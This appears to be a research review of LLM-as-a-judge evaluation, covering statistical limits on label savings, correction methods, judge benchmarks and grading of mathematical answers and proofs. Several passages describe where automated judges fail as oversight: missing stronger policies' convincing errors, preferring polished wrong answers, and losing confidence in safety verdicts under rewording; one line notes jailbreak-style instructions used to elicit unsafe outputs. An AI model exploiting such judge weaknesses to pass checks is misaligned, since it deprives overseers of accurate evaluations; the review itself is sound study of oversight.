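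Having Llama-3.1-405B give probabilities instead of verdicts raised the factor for every model. The factor slightly exceeded two for Llama-3-70B, which was five points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was stronger than the judge. A separate theorem extends the limit to judges that give probabilities, but only for prediction-powered inference, not for every unbiased method.

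### Where the limit does not hold

The theorem applies to unbiased estimates of an average score from a random sample of outputs. It does not limit how useful a judge can be for training or for picking the best of several outputs. It also does not cover policies that succeed less than half the time, because it requires the judge's agreement rate to be above 50% but below the policy's success rate.

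The theorem's most important assumption is that judging is about as hard as doing the task. A judge with a much easier task, such as checking a completed Sudoku, can have an agreement rate far above the policy's success rate. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the policy, the limit becomes 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could in principle save three quarters of the labels, and one that makes a tenth as many could save 95%. The theorem therefore applies where the judge has to do roughly the same work as the policy and does it worse. It is not an argument against scalable oversight in domains where checking stays easy as policies improve.

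A developer might also get past the limit by choosing which outputs to label. If a judge caught every error, nobody would need to label the outputs it accepts. For the ideal judge described above, labeling only the rejected outputs would raise the factor from 1.8 to 9. But the developer would have to know that the accepted outputs contained no errors, and usually some do. For the judge in the running example, the best division of labels between accepted and rejected outputs gives a factor of only about 1.06.

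### What the 2026 work on corrections changes

Some of the newer work compares ways of making the correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposed an older method from medical testing, the Rogan-Gladen correction. It estimates p and q from labelled outputs and then solves for the success rate:

b = (a + q − 1)/(p + q − 1)

The denominator is only 0.15 for the strong policy, so an error of one point in the judge's acceptance rate becomes an error of almost seven points in the estimate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than prediction-powered inference for any imperfect judge that beats chance. They also show that, for yes-or-no verdicts, prediction-powered inference with the best λ is as precise as any method of this kind can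 be. A better formula will therefore not raise the limit unless it uses more information or accepts some bias.

Their test on real data used human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, with 10% of the votes as labels and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In several cases, the judges' uncorrected 90% confidence intervals never contained the true win rate. The tuned corrections fixed this, with intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen. Yet by the standard formula, the same 40 to 50 votes would give an interval about 0.25 wide without a judge. GPT-5.2's measured error rates imply that using it could reduce the number of labels needed by 2% to 22%. Those rates come from very few votes, but they suggest that even a judge much newer than GPT-4 can add little when the models are closely matched and human preference is the ground truth.

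*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* reduces error a little further by accepting a small bias in return for less noise. It restricts p and q to plausible ranges estimated from the labels. This cut squared error by up to about 9%, or up to about 30% when the researchers also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. A 30% cut is equivalent to having roughly 40% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

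Grouping outputs by judge score provides much of the benefit by itself. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) sorted outputs into ten groups by judge score, had people label the same share of each group, and took a weighted average of the labels. Adding the best correction of the kind used in prediction-powered inference reduced squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Labelling some groups more heavily sometimes gave larger gains, but it backfired when the judge was confident about outputs on which human verdicts varied. A strong policy's convincing errors could easily cause this.

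The fall in error detection makes it risky to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for each new policy, even though doing so saves labels. If the developer in the running example applies the weak policy's p and q to the strong policy, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a success rate of 97.7%. The true rate is 90% and the uncorrected figure was 93.5%, so the correction more than doubles the error.

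*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which reusing one set of judge error rates for two models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, tested on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. For one judge, Gemma 4 31B, p + q − 1 (0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect judge) was 0.18 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 on Qwen's. Mistral Large, a judge from another company, showed a similar gap, so a shared model family probably isn't the main cause. Fiedler recommends measuring p + q − 1 separately for each model before sharing a correction, which uses some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

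The savings rule also has a version for comparing two systems on the same prompts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of labels saved is then the squared correlation between the judge's score differences and the human score differences. Recognising that a prompt is hard for both systems therefore doesn't help a judge save labels. It has to tell which system did better on each prompt, which is difficult when both are strong.

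Adding more judges does not get around the limit either, because their errors overlap. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared a panel of 32 models with human answers on three language-inference tasks, where people often disagree. The panel matched the spread of human answers about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. Extending the trend to an unlimited number of similar judges raised that equivalent number of people by only about 4% to 6%.

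Leaderboards still need more human votes than they get. On Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of models, the top model on the mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 could have belonged anywhere from 1st to 29th place. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines judge scores with votes on such a site, which cut evaluation costs by up to 53% in simulations. The paper also proves that a site with an imperfect judge must keep sending some randomly chosen pairs of models to human voters for its confidence intervals to stay valid.

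## What the general judge benchmarks show by domain

Human labels for each new policy are expensive, so developers also compare judges on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts, outputs and labels that anyone can use. Most of the available scores by domain come from these benchmarks. They are weaker evidence of whether judges keep up with new policies, because the outputs stay the same while policies improve.

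### How a judge benchmark works

A typical benchmark gives the judge a prompt and two outputs, one good and one bad, and counts how often the judge chooses the good one. A reward model's choice is the output it scores higher.

Benchmark builders decide which output is good in different ways. For MT-Bench, people voted on pairs of chat answers. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) uses exam and contest questions with known answers. RewardBench, an early and widely used test of reward models, reuses data from older benchmarks. It has 2,984 cases, which *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) divides into chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. RewardBench soon became too easy. Tan and colleagues report accuracies of up to 97% on its mathematics and coding parts, and suspect that developers had trained reward models on some of the same data.

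Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 as a harder successor to RewardBench, and leading models score about 20 points lower on it. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are requests from real users that no earlier benchmark had used. For most prompts, the judge must pick the one good output out of four, so a random choice is right 25% of the time.

A judge's accuracy looks worse when it picks the best of four outputs than when it picks the better of two. If its ratings of good and bad outputs follow bell curves of equal width, 66% accuracy on best of four corresponds to about 83% on pairs, and 42% corresponds to about 66%.

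### Scores by domain

The table combines RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench with two other benchmarks. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reward models prefer correct answers to well-presented ones. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on images. The third column gives the scores of the judge that led overall in each benchmark's own paper. The last column comes from *RM-OPD*, an October 2026 paper that tested one new reward model on safety, mathematics and code.

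| Domain | Benchmark | Leader in the benchmark's paper | *RM-OPD* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | RewardBench 2 | 98.4% | – |
| Safety | RewardBench 2 | 96.7% | 70.2% |
| Factuality | RewardBench 2 | 84.6% | – |
| Mathematics | RewardBench 2 | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Precise instructions | RewardBench 2 | 66.3% | – |
| Safety | RM-Bench | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| Mathematics | RM-Bench | 60.6% | 91.3% |
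| Code | RM-Bench | 54.5% | 60.6% |
| Reasoning puzzles | JudgeBench | 89.8% | – |
| Mathematics | JudgeBench | 87.5% | 77.8% |
| Code | JudgeBench | 100% | 68.5% |
| College-level knowledge | JudgeBench | 67.5% | – |
| Images | Multimodal RewardBench 2 | 75–80% | – |

The RewardBench 2 leader, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, is a reward model with only 8 billion parameters. *Human-AI Curation Synergy* appears to describe its training, on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models had selected together. Its average of 84.1% beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model used as an LLM judge, at 79.5%. But Gemini led by 12 points in mathematics, with 89.8%, and trailed by 18 points on staying on topic. (The averages include a sixth set, which tests whether a judge treats equally good answers alike, such as "red" and "green" for a colour of the rainbow.)

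Training data alone can shift a judge's strengths. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B on two collections of preference pairs. Training on one collection gave scores of 75% on factuality and 76% on staying on topic, while training on the other gave 63% on factuality and 92% on staying on topic. In mathematics, the underlying model mattered more. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is good at mathematics for its size, scored 71.6%, slightly above one built on Llama 3.1 70B.

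The same domain can be much harder to judge in one benchmark than in another. The model in *RM-OPD* scored 95% on coding in the original RewardBench, 68% in JudgeBench and 61% in RM-Bench. RewardBench pairs correct code with code that contains a bug. In the other two benchmarks, both programs are a model's attempts at the same problem, and one happens to fail. Some of the sets are also small. The JudgeBench percentages in *RM-OPD* are consistent with 73 coding pairs, so the 9.6 points the model lost there when one training step was left out amount to seven pairs.

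### Precise instructions

Precise instructions were the hardest domain in RewardBench 2 for all 21 judges in the paper's main results, even though a programmatic check is easiest to write in this domain. The judges' scores there ranged from 35% to 66%, with a median of 45%.

Malik and colleagues added a constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u", to ordinary requests and used a short function to check whether each output met it. One request is for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The good output does this, while some of the bad ones give much the same explanation with an emoji only at the very end. All four outputs come from the same model, so that a judge can't identify the good one from differences in general quality.

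The bad outputs in the on-topic set are much easier to spot. They are answers to a version of the request that a language model changed slightly. When a user asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, one bad output discusses the bombing's effect on later international relations. A judge can notice the wrong subject from a general impression, without checking every sentence as it must for a missing emoji.

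The top score of 66% comes from only 160 prompts, so its margin of error is about seven points. The low scores across all the judges are stronger evidence. Claude Opus 4, a leading model in 2025, scored 42%, about the same as much smaller reward models.

A developer can check the constraint with the function and use a learned judge for everything else, but only if someone can write the function. Learned judges may be just as weak on exact requirements that are harder to check with code, such as a requirement that a summary mention every objection raised in a meeting.

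### When style outweighed correctness

In 2024, reward models often preferred a polished wrong answer to a plain correct one. For RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write correct and wrong answers to the same questions, then rewrite each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and bullet points. In the hardest comparisons, the correct answer was plainer than the wrong one.

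On these comparisons, the best reward model overall scored 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, well below the 50% expected by chance. Style therefore affected its choice more than correctness did. Averaged over all combinations of styles, it was right 61% of the time in mathematics and 55% in code.

In one example about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition, a reward model gave the correct answer a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong, lowered the score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores give the correct answer a 50.2% chance of being preferred to the short wrong answer and a 45.5% chance of being preferred to the long one.

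Scores in mathematics have since risen much more than scores in code. In 2024, the best average mathematics score among the top 20 models was 71%, while the model in *RM-OPD* scored 91%. The best code score in 2024 was 59%, and the *RM-OPD* model scored 61%. This is only one model, but its results suggest that judging code from its text alone was still difficult in late 2026.

### Correct answers and preferred answers

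Norman and colleagues tested 21 LLM judges on identifying correct answers and on predicting human preferences. The models were released between April 2024 and March 2026, and most ran with extended reasoning switched off or tightly limited. On JudgeBench, which pairs a correct answer with a wrong one, GPT-4o chose correctly 67% of the time, GPT-4.1 75%, GPT-5.4 81% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96%. On MT-Bench, which tests agreement with human preferences, every judge scored between 79% and 85%, and the three OpenAI models were within a point of one another.

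Judges' scores on MT-Bench probably have little room left to rise, because people disagree about which answer is better. In the original MT-Bench study, two people agreed on roughly 80% of comparisons. At that rate, if every comparison were equally clear, a judge that always chose the majority's favourite would match a single person's vote about 89% of the time. If instead some comparisons were obvious and people split evenly on the rest, the limit would be 80%. The best judges score between these two limits, so their scores could stay flat even if judges were still improving.

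Norman and colleagues report that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 points. This gap may come largely from ties, which raw agreement excludes and kappa apparently includes. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70 if the two labels were equally common, but its reported kappa is 0.51. Kappa would fall to 0.51 if people called a tie in about 15% of comparisons and the judge never did.

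Ties may also affect the top JudgeBench score, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 96%. The model's kappa there is 0.84, which fits an accuracy of about 92%, so the 96% may exclude pairs that the judge called ties. Claude Opus 4.6 has a slightly lower raw score (95.6%) but a higher kappa (0.88).

The original JudgeBench paper reports a lower score for GPT-4o, 57%, because it uses a stricter rule. Tan and colleagues ran each judge twice, with the two answers in opposite orders, and counted a verdict that flipped as wrong. Without ties, a flipped verdict is right in one of the two orders, so the strict score is the ordinary accuracy minus half the share of verdicts that flip. In the 2026 study, GPT-4o-mini had 68% ordinary accuracy and flipped on 38% of pairs, which implies a strict score of 49%, close to the 50% that Tan and colleagues measured.

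Under the strict rule, a judge that guessed at random each time would score only 25%, because it has to be right in both orders. The paper describes GPT-4o as barely better than random guessing, but that compares its strict score with the usual 50% baseline.

Judges change their verdicts more often when judging correctness. The median judge in the 2026 study changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions, changing their verdicts on about 2% of JudgeBench pairs.

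JudgeBench's results by domain also show a limit of reasoning. The reasoning models that Tan and colleagues tested, which work through a problem at length before answering, all did worst on college-level knowledge. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, judged all 42 coding pairs correctly but only 67.5% of the knowledge pairs. A judge can find a mistake in a program by tracing through it, but more reasoning does not supply a fact it never learned.

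Reward models had the opposite weakness. Four of the five that Tan and colleagues tested scored exactly 50% on the coding pairs, and the fifth scored 55%. Because a reward model scores each answer separately, guessing would score 50%.

The general-purpose LLM judges were also weaker at judging code than at writing it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the coding problems but chose the correct program in only 64% of pairs. In mathematics, GPT-4o solved 59% of the problems and judged 75% of the pairs correctly. The test favoured solving, because a judge had to choose correctly with each pair shown in both orders, while a solver needed only one correct answer. This makes the coding gap harder to interpret and the mathematics result more striking.

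### Safety scores are high but fragile

Reward models did well on the safety sets of both RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, partly because the good and bad outputs look very different. In RM-Bench, the good response to a harmful request is a refusal, and the bad one contains the harmful information. Liu and colleagues examined a large reward model that scored correctness separately from length. Its correctness scores clearly separated good from bad outputs in safety, but the two groups overlapped heavily in mathematics and code.

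A judge might also score well on RewardBench 2's safety prompts by preferring refusals, because each prompt comes with one output that at least partly declines and three that comply. RM-Bench guards against this by including 157 harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, alongside 284 harmful ones. For the harmless requests, the judge should prefer the helpful answer.

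Training a judge on new data can make it worse at judging safety. *VERA* (2026) reports this for judges adapted to general preference data without any training aimed at safety. Accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety set fell from 81% to 50% for a judge with 8 billion parameters, and from 81% to 57% for one with 14 billion. Retraining judges to keep them current could therefore weaken their safety judgement. Singh and colleagues found that training on newer models' answers did little harm to a judge's grading of older models, but they tested only mathematics.

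Rewording can also weaken a judge's preference for the safe output. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 reward models on RM-Bench with ten changes that should not affect which output is better. Five altered the prompt, with changes such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five altered the outputs, with changes such as synonyms, extra formatting or a translation. It measured each model's confidence as the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the better output.

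These changes lowered confidence far more in chat and safety than in mathematics and code. In chat, for which the paper gives full results, synonyms significantly reduced the confidence of 20 models, and translation did the same for 22. Both groups included the RewardBench 2 leader.

Lower confidence does not always change the verdict, so these results don't show how many safety judgements would be wrong. The contrast with mathematics and code may also be partly misleading. Many of the same reward models were close to guessing on RM-Bench's code, so their confidence was already low and could not fall much further.

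LLM judges did better in a small test. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, changed the wording, length and layout of answers and checked whether four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still gave the expected verdict. The judges were fairly robust on two safety benchmarks, FORTRESS and HarmBench, but much less so when grading school essays from 1 to 6. Changes to spacing and indentation generally caused more errors than paraphrasing did. Each of these benchmarks contributed only ten answers, so one changed verdict moved a score by ten percentage points.

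A change in wording may noticeably shift a numerical reward but leave a yes-or-no safety verdict unchanged. If so, this sensitivity to wording matters more in training, where the policy responds to small differences in reward, than in evaluations that only count violations. The two studies used different judges and measures, so their results cannot settle this.

### Images

Judges are still clearly worse than people at comparing images. Multimodal RewardBench 2 has four tasks, each with 1,000 expert-labelled pairs: creating images from text, editing them, producing text and images together, and using images to reason. Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge, chose the experts' favourite in 75–80% of pairs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 66–75%, and GPT-4o reached 59%. People exceeded 90%.

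Hu and colleagues kept only pairs on which the experts strongly agreed. This raises the human score and means the judges' mistakes were on fairly clear cases.

### Stored outputs come from older policies

A rising benchmark score means that judges are getting better at grading a fixed set of outputs, but not necessarily that they are keeping pace with the current models they have to judge. GPT-4o wrote all of JudgeBench's answers and most of RM-Bench's. Apart from a few written by hand, RewardBench 2's outputs come from models released in 2024 or earlier. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, scores 96% on JudgeBench, it is checking the work of GPT-4o, a much weaker model, whereas scalable oversight requires weaker judges to check stronger models.

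Tan and colleagues tested how much the choice of policy matters by building a second set of 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is stronger than GPT-4o on these questions. All five judges did worse on the new set. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 52% to 45%, and GPT-4o from 57% to 54%. Claude fell from 64% to 45%, probably in part because it was judging its own mistakes. The two sets contain different questions, so the policy may not be the only reason for the drop.

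Some of the errors in RewardBench 2 are easier to detect than those a capable model would make. More than half of its factuality prompts use outputs from models instructed to insert subtle mistakes, and Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble with mistakes made without such an instruction. Recent models declined the safety prompts so reliably that the researchers also needed weak models, a deliberately unsafe model and instructions designed to defeat safety training to get responses that complied. A judge's 97% on the safety set is therefore weak evidence that it would catch a capable model giving harmful help in a less obvious way.

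Builders can refresh a benchmark with a new policy's outputs by using JudgeBench's method, which samples several answers to each question and keeps the questions that produce both a correct and a wrong one. This is easy where a program can label the answers. In other domains, people or another learned judge must label them.

Refreshing also becomes harder as policies improve. If a policy is right 99% of the time on every question, drawing eight answers produces at least one mistake on only about 8% of questions. When Malik and colleagues tested how well reward models choose the best of 16 outputs, they used a relatively weak policy because the stronger ones gave too many correct answers to tell the reward models apart.

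### Labels that come from other judges

Some benchmarks measure agreement with another learned judge rather than with the truth. For RewardBench 2's factuality set, GPT-4o first labeled outputs as accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate output from each set of four, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30% of prompts on which the two models disagreed. People checked only a sample of the results.

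This process distorts scores in two ways. If GPT-4o and Claude make the same mistake, as strong models often do, the wrong label stays in the benchmark and a judge that answers correctly loses a point. The dropped prompts were also probably harder than average, so judges score higher on the remaining ones than they would on a natural sample.

The factuality labels are uncertain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had confirmed all of them, yet it scored only 73% when tested as an ordinary judge. One prompt asked for the most accurate output and the other for the best, but with that change the model rejected about a quarter of the answers it had approved. The leader's 85% on factuality is therefore less certain than its 66% on precise instructions, where a program set the labels.

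Labels that people have checked can be wrong too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for doubtful labels in RewardBench 2. In one safety item, a user asks for a script for a *Game of Thrones* episode. The benchmark scores a refusal on copyright grounds as better than a short piece of fan fiction, although the request is harmless. In another, the user asks for a Big Mac sauce recipe, and both outputs give a reasonable one.

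The audit found doubtful labels on six of the 450 safety items (1.3%), fewer than in any other part of the benchmark. The leading judge's error rate on the safety set is 3.3%, so up to 40% of its errors could be on items with doubtful labels.

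## Mathematics: final answers, written proofs and formal proofs

Judging mathematics involves three tasks that require very different amounts of understanding. A judge of final answers only has to decide whether an answer matches a known one. A judge of written proofs has to follow the argument and notice any gaps. With a formal proof, a program checks the argument, so a person or a model only has to decide whether the statement it proves is the intended one.

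### Final answers

Even final answers need some judgement, because the same answer can be written in many ways. "All real numbers except −4" is the same set as (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞), but a program that compares text would mark them as different. Developers therefore often give an LLM judge the reference answer and ask whether the model's answer matches it.

*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A mathematician read every problem twice, edited 647 and set aside 247, most of which depended on an image or asked for a proof or an estimate. The remaining 4,181 problems form the cleaned set in a revision called Omni-MATH-2.

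Five policies answered these problems, and two judges graded every answer against the reference. Omni-Judge is a low-cost open model that the Omni-MATH team trained for this task. GPT-5 mini is a newer general-purpose model from OpenAI. The last two columns of the table give Omni-Judge's score minus GPT-5 mini's, in percentage points, for the easiest and hardest quarters of the problems.

| Policy | Omni-Judge | GPT-5 mini | Gap, easiest | Gap, hardest |
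|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% | −3.3 | −12.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% | −1.5 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% | −3.1 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% | −2.5 | −6.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro comes third under Omni-Judge and first under GPT-5 mini. On the hardest quarter, switching judges shifts Gemini's score relative to Kimi's by about 16 points. The two judges also differ widely in calculus, by 9 to 12 points for three of the policies, perhaps because calculus answers are often expressions that can be written in several forms.

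Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed, to find out which judge was right. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the cases where the benchmark was not at fault, usually because it misjudged whether two answers were equal.

Omni-Judge's 96.4% error rate covers only the answers on which the two judges disagreed, and they agreed on 92% of GPT-5's answers. The sample suggests that Omni-Judge misgraded about 7% of all GPT-5's answers, plus any that both judges got wrong. That error rate is larger than the gap between most neighbouring policies in the table. GPT-5's two scores differ by only one point because errors in opposite directions nearly cancel. The figures imply that Omni-Judge rejected about 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected.

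### Two expressions for the same number

One disagreement came from a Chinese olympiad problem. It asks for the smallest value that a certain sum can take when the numbers 1 to n may be put in any order. The reference leaves the answer as a sum over i from 1 to n, while GPT-5 gave a short formula:

reference: sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1)

GPT-5: n(n + 1)/3, rounded up to a whole number

For n = 5 the reference gives 1 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10, and the formula gives 5 × 6/3 = 10. We can show that they always agree by splitting the sum where 2i − 1 stops being the smaller term, which happens once 3i exceeds n + 2. The m terms before the split are the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on, which add up to m². The remaining terms count down from n − m to 1 and add up to (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2.

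If n is a multiple of 3, say n = 3t, then m = t and the total is t² + t(2t + 1) = 3t² + t, which equals n(n + 1)/3. The total also equals n(n + 1)/3 when n is one less than a multiple of 3. When n is one more than a multiple of 3, the total exceeds n(n + 1)/3 by 1/3, so it equals n(n + 1)/3 rounded up.

Omni-Judge rejected GPT-5's answer because it contained a rounding function and the reference did not. GPT-5 mini split the sum in the same way as above and accepted the answer. Omni-Judge also failed on much easier cases. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 when the reference was 1/2 + √93/6.

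### When the answer key is wrong

A better judge does not help when the reference answer is wrong. Fourteen of the 100 audited disagreements involved a faulty problem or answer key. One problem is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many. For example, it omits (9, 2), for which mn − 1 = 17 and m² + n² = 85 = 5 × 17. GPT-5 described all the pairs correctly. GPT-5 mini, which was told to trust the key, marked GPT-5's answer wrong, and Omni-Judge accepted the answer on faulty reasoning.

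Both judges almost always rejected replies pointing out that a problem could not be solved. On 28 of the problems that had lost their image, GPT-5 replied that it needed the missing information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. Because of such errors, even a perfect policy would score below 100%.

Grading final answers is close to solved when the answer key is clean and the judge is strong. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade answers to 400 olympiad problems that specialists had chosen and rewritten to have clear short answers. It accepted 517 of the 525 answers that human graders marked correct and rejected 274 of the 275 they marked wrong. Because the judge has the reference answer, it does not have to solve the problem, and its task need not get harder as the policy gets stronger.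 Omni-Judge also had references, and its results show that a reference helps only a judge that can recognise a match.

### Written proofs, step by step

A correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning, and many problems ask for a proof instead of a final answer. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judges can find the faulty steps in a solution. It contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Fifty-two annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked a needed justification or relied on an earlier wrong step. By this standard, 58% of the steps were correct, but only 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout.

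The researchers tested 29 judges without reference solutions, and the table shows six of them. The agreement rates can be calculated from the other two columns and the numbers of correct and wrong steps.

| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 84% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 75% |
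| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 10% | 61% |
| Accepting every step | 100% | 0% | 58% |

The judges accept correct steps at similar rates but vary widely in how many wrong steps they catch, and the weakest accept nearly everything. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. The human annotator rejected the step, while Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted it without mentioning the gap.

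Good results on easier tests did not carry over to Hard2Verify. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution separately. It scored 78 out of 100 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, an older benchmark with easier problems and solutions written by weaker models. On Hard2Verify it scored 37. Both scores average the true positive and true negative rates in a way that keeps the result low if either rate is low.

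### Why judging can beat solving while errors still escape

Pandit and colleagues also had the three policies judge their own solutions. On a given problem, a model nearly always judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. They take this as a hopeful sign that a judge may not need to be as strong as the policy. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that judges miss strong policies' errors.

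The two findings are compatible because a judge can easily beat the policy's success rate. A judge that accepts every step matches that rate, and any judge that rejects more wrong steps than correct ones exceeds it. Over all 200 solutions, GPT-4.1 rejected about 110 of the 780 wrong steps and 19 of the 1,080 correct ones. Its agreement was therefore five points above the policies' success rate, even though it missed 86% of the errors.

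The policies' accuracy is lower still on whole solutions, of which 21% were correct. GPT-4.1 accepted 41 of the 42 correct solutions but rejected only 32 of the 158 flawed ones, so it judged 36.5% of the solutions correctly. This is higher than the policies' 21%, but a judge that rejected every solution would have been right 79% of the time.

If GPT-5 kept the error rates in the table, it would fall behind the policy on agreement once the policy got more than about 93% of its steps right. If 950 of every 1,000 steps were correct, GPT-5 would reject about 54 of the correct steps and 39 of the 50 wrong ones. GPT-5 was ahead on Hard2Verify partly because the problems were hard for models of 2025.

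The studies also count errors differently. Zhou and colleagues counted whole wrong answers, whereas Hard2Verify counts every step that depends on a mistake. One early mistake can make many later steps wrong, and a judge that notices it can reject them all. Locating the first mistake is harder than recognizing that a solution is flawed. GPT-5 identified 148 of the 158 flawed solutions as flawed when it graded them step by step, but when asked to name the first wrong step, it was right for only 99.

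Hard2Verify shows the effect of policy strength. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught a larger share of the errors in solutions by Claude, the weakest of the three policies, than in solutions by the other two. Claude missed most of the stronger models' errors, and a judge weaker than the policy is the case that matters for scalable oversight. Comparing a model's judging with its solving does not test that case, because a model that judges its own work is as strong as the policy.

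### University proofs

The same arithmetic helps explain why judges can look too generous in one branch of mathematics and too strict in another. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) contains 272 problems from ten subjects at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models wrote proofs, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading them from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or more counting as a pass. Seven LLM judges then graded the same proofs, using instructions the experts had refined.

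The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. The table shows three of the judges.

| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was closest to the experts', but mainly because its errors offset one another. It passed two fifths of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3% of the sound ones, the highest rate of false rejections among the seven judges.

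A close match on the overall pass rate is therefore weak evidence of how a judge would handle a stronger policy. The experts passed 86.4% of the proofs by Gemini 3.0 Pro, the best of the five models, so a judge that passed every one of them would agree with the experts 86.4% of the time. If the judges' error rates held for those proofs, DeepSeek-V3 would agree with the experts on about 84% of them, so it would have fallen behind, and GPT-5.2 Pro would agree on about 87%, barely above that baseline. Both estimates are too high if Gemini's errors are harder to spot than the other models'.

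In combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging objects, judges gave much higher scores than the experts did. Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 too high on average, and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 too high. Some judges were too strict in complex analysis, where Grok 4's scores were 0.15 too low and DeepSeek-V3's were 0.14 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that models reward combinatorial arguments that merely look rigorous, and that in complex analysis models penalise proofs for leaving out routine steps, though experts accept such omissions.

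Much of this pattern could arise because the share of sound proofs differs between subjects, even if the judge's error rates do not. Suppose DeepSeek-V3 passes 39.6% of flawed proofs and fails 12.3% of sound ones in every subject. It would then overstate the pass rate by 19 percentage points where 40% of proofs are sound (0.6 × 39.6 − 0.4 × 12.3) and understate it by 10 points where 95% are sound.

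In combinatorics, the experts passed only 27% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs and 9% of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's, while the leading models passed nearly everything in complex analysis. The subject comparison uses average scores instead of pass rates, so the calculation is only approximate. Separate true positive and true negative rates for each subject would show whether judges apply different standards.

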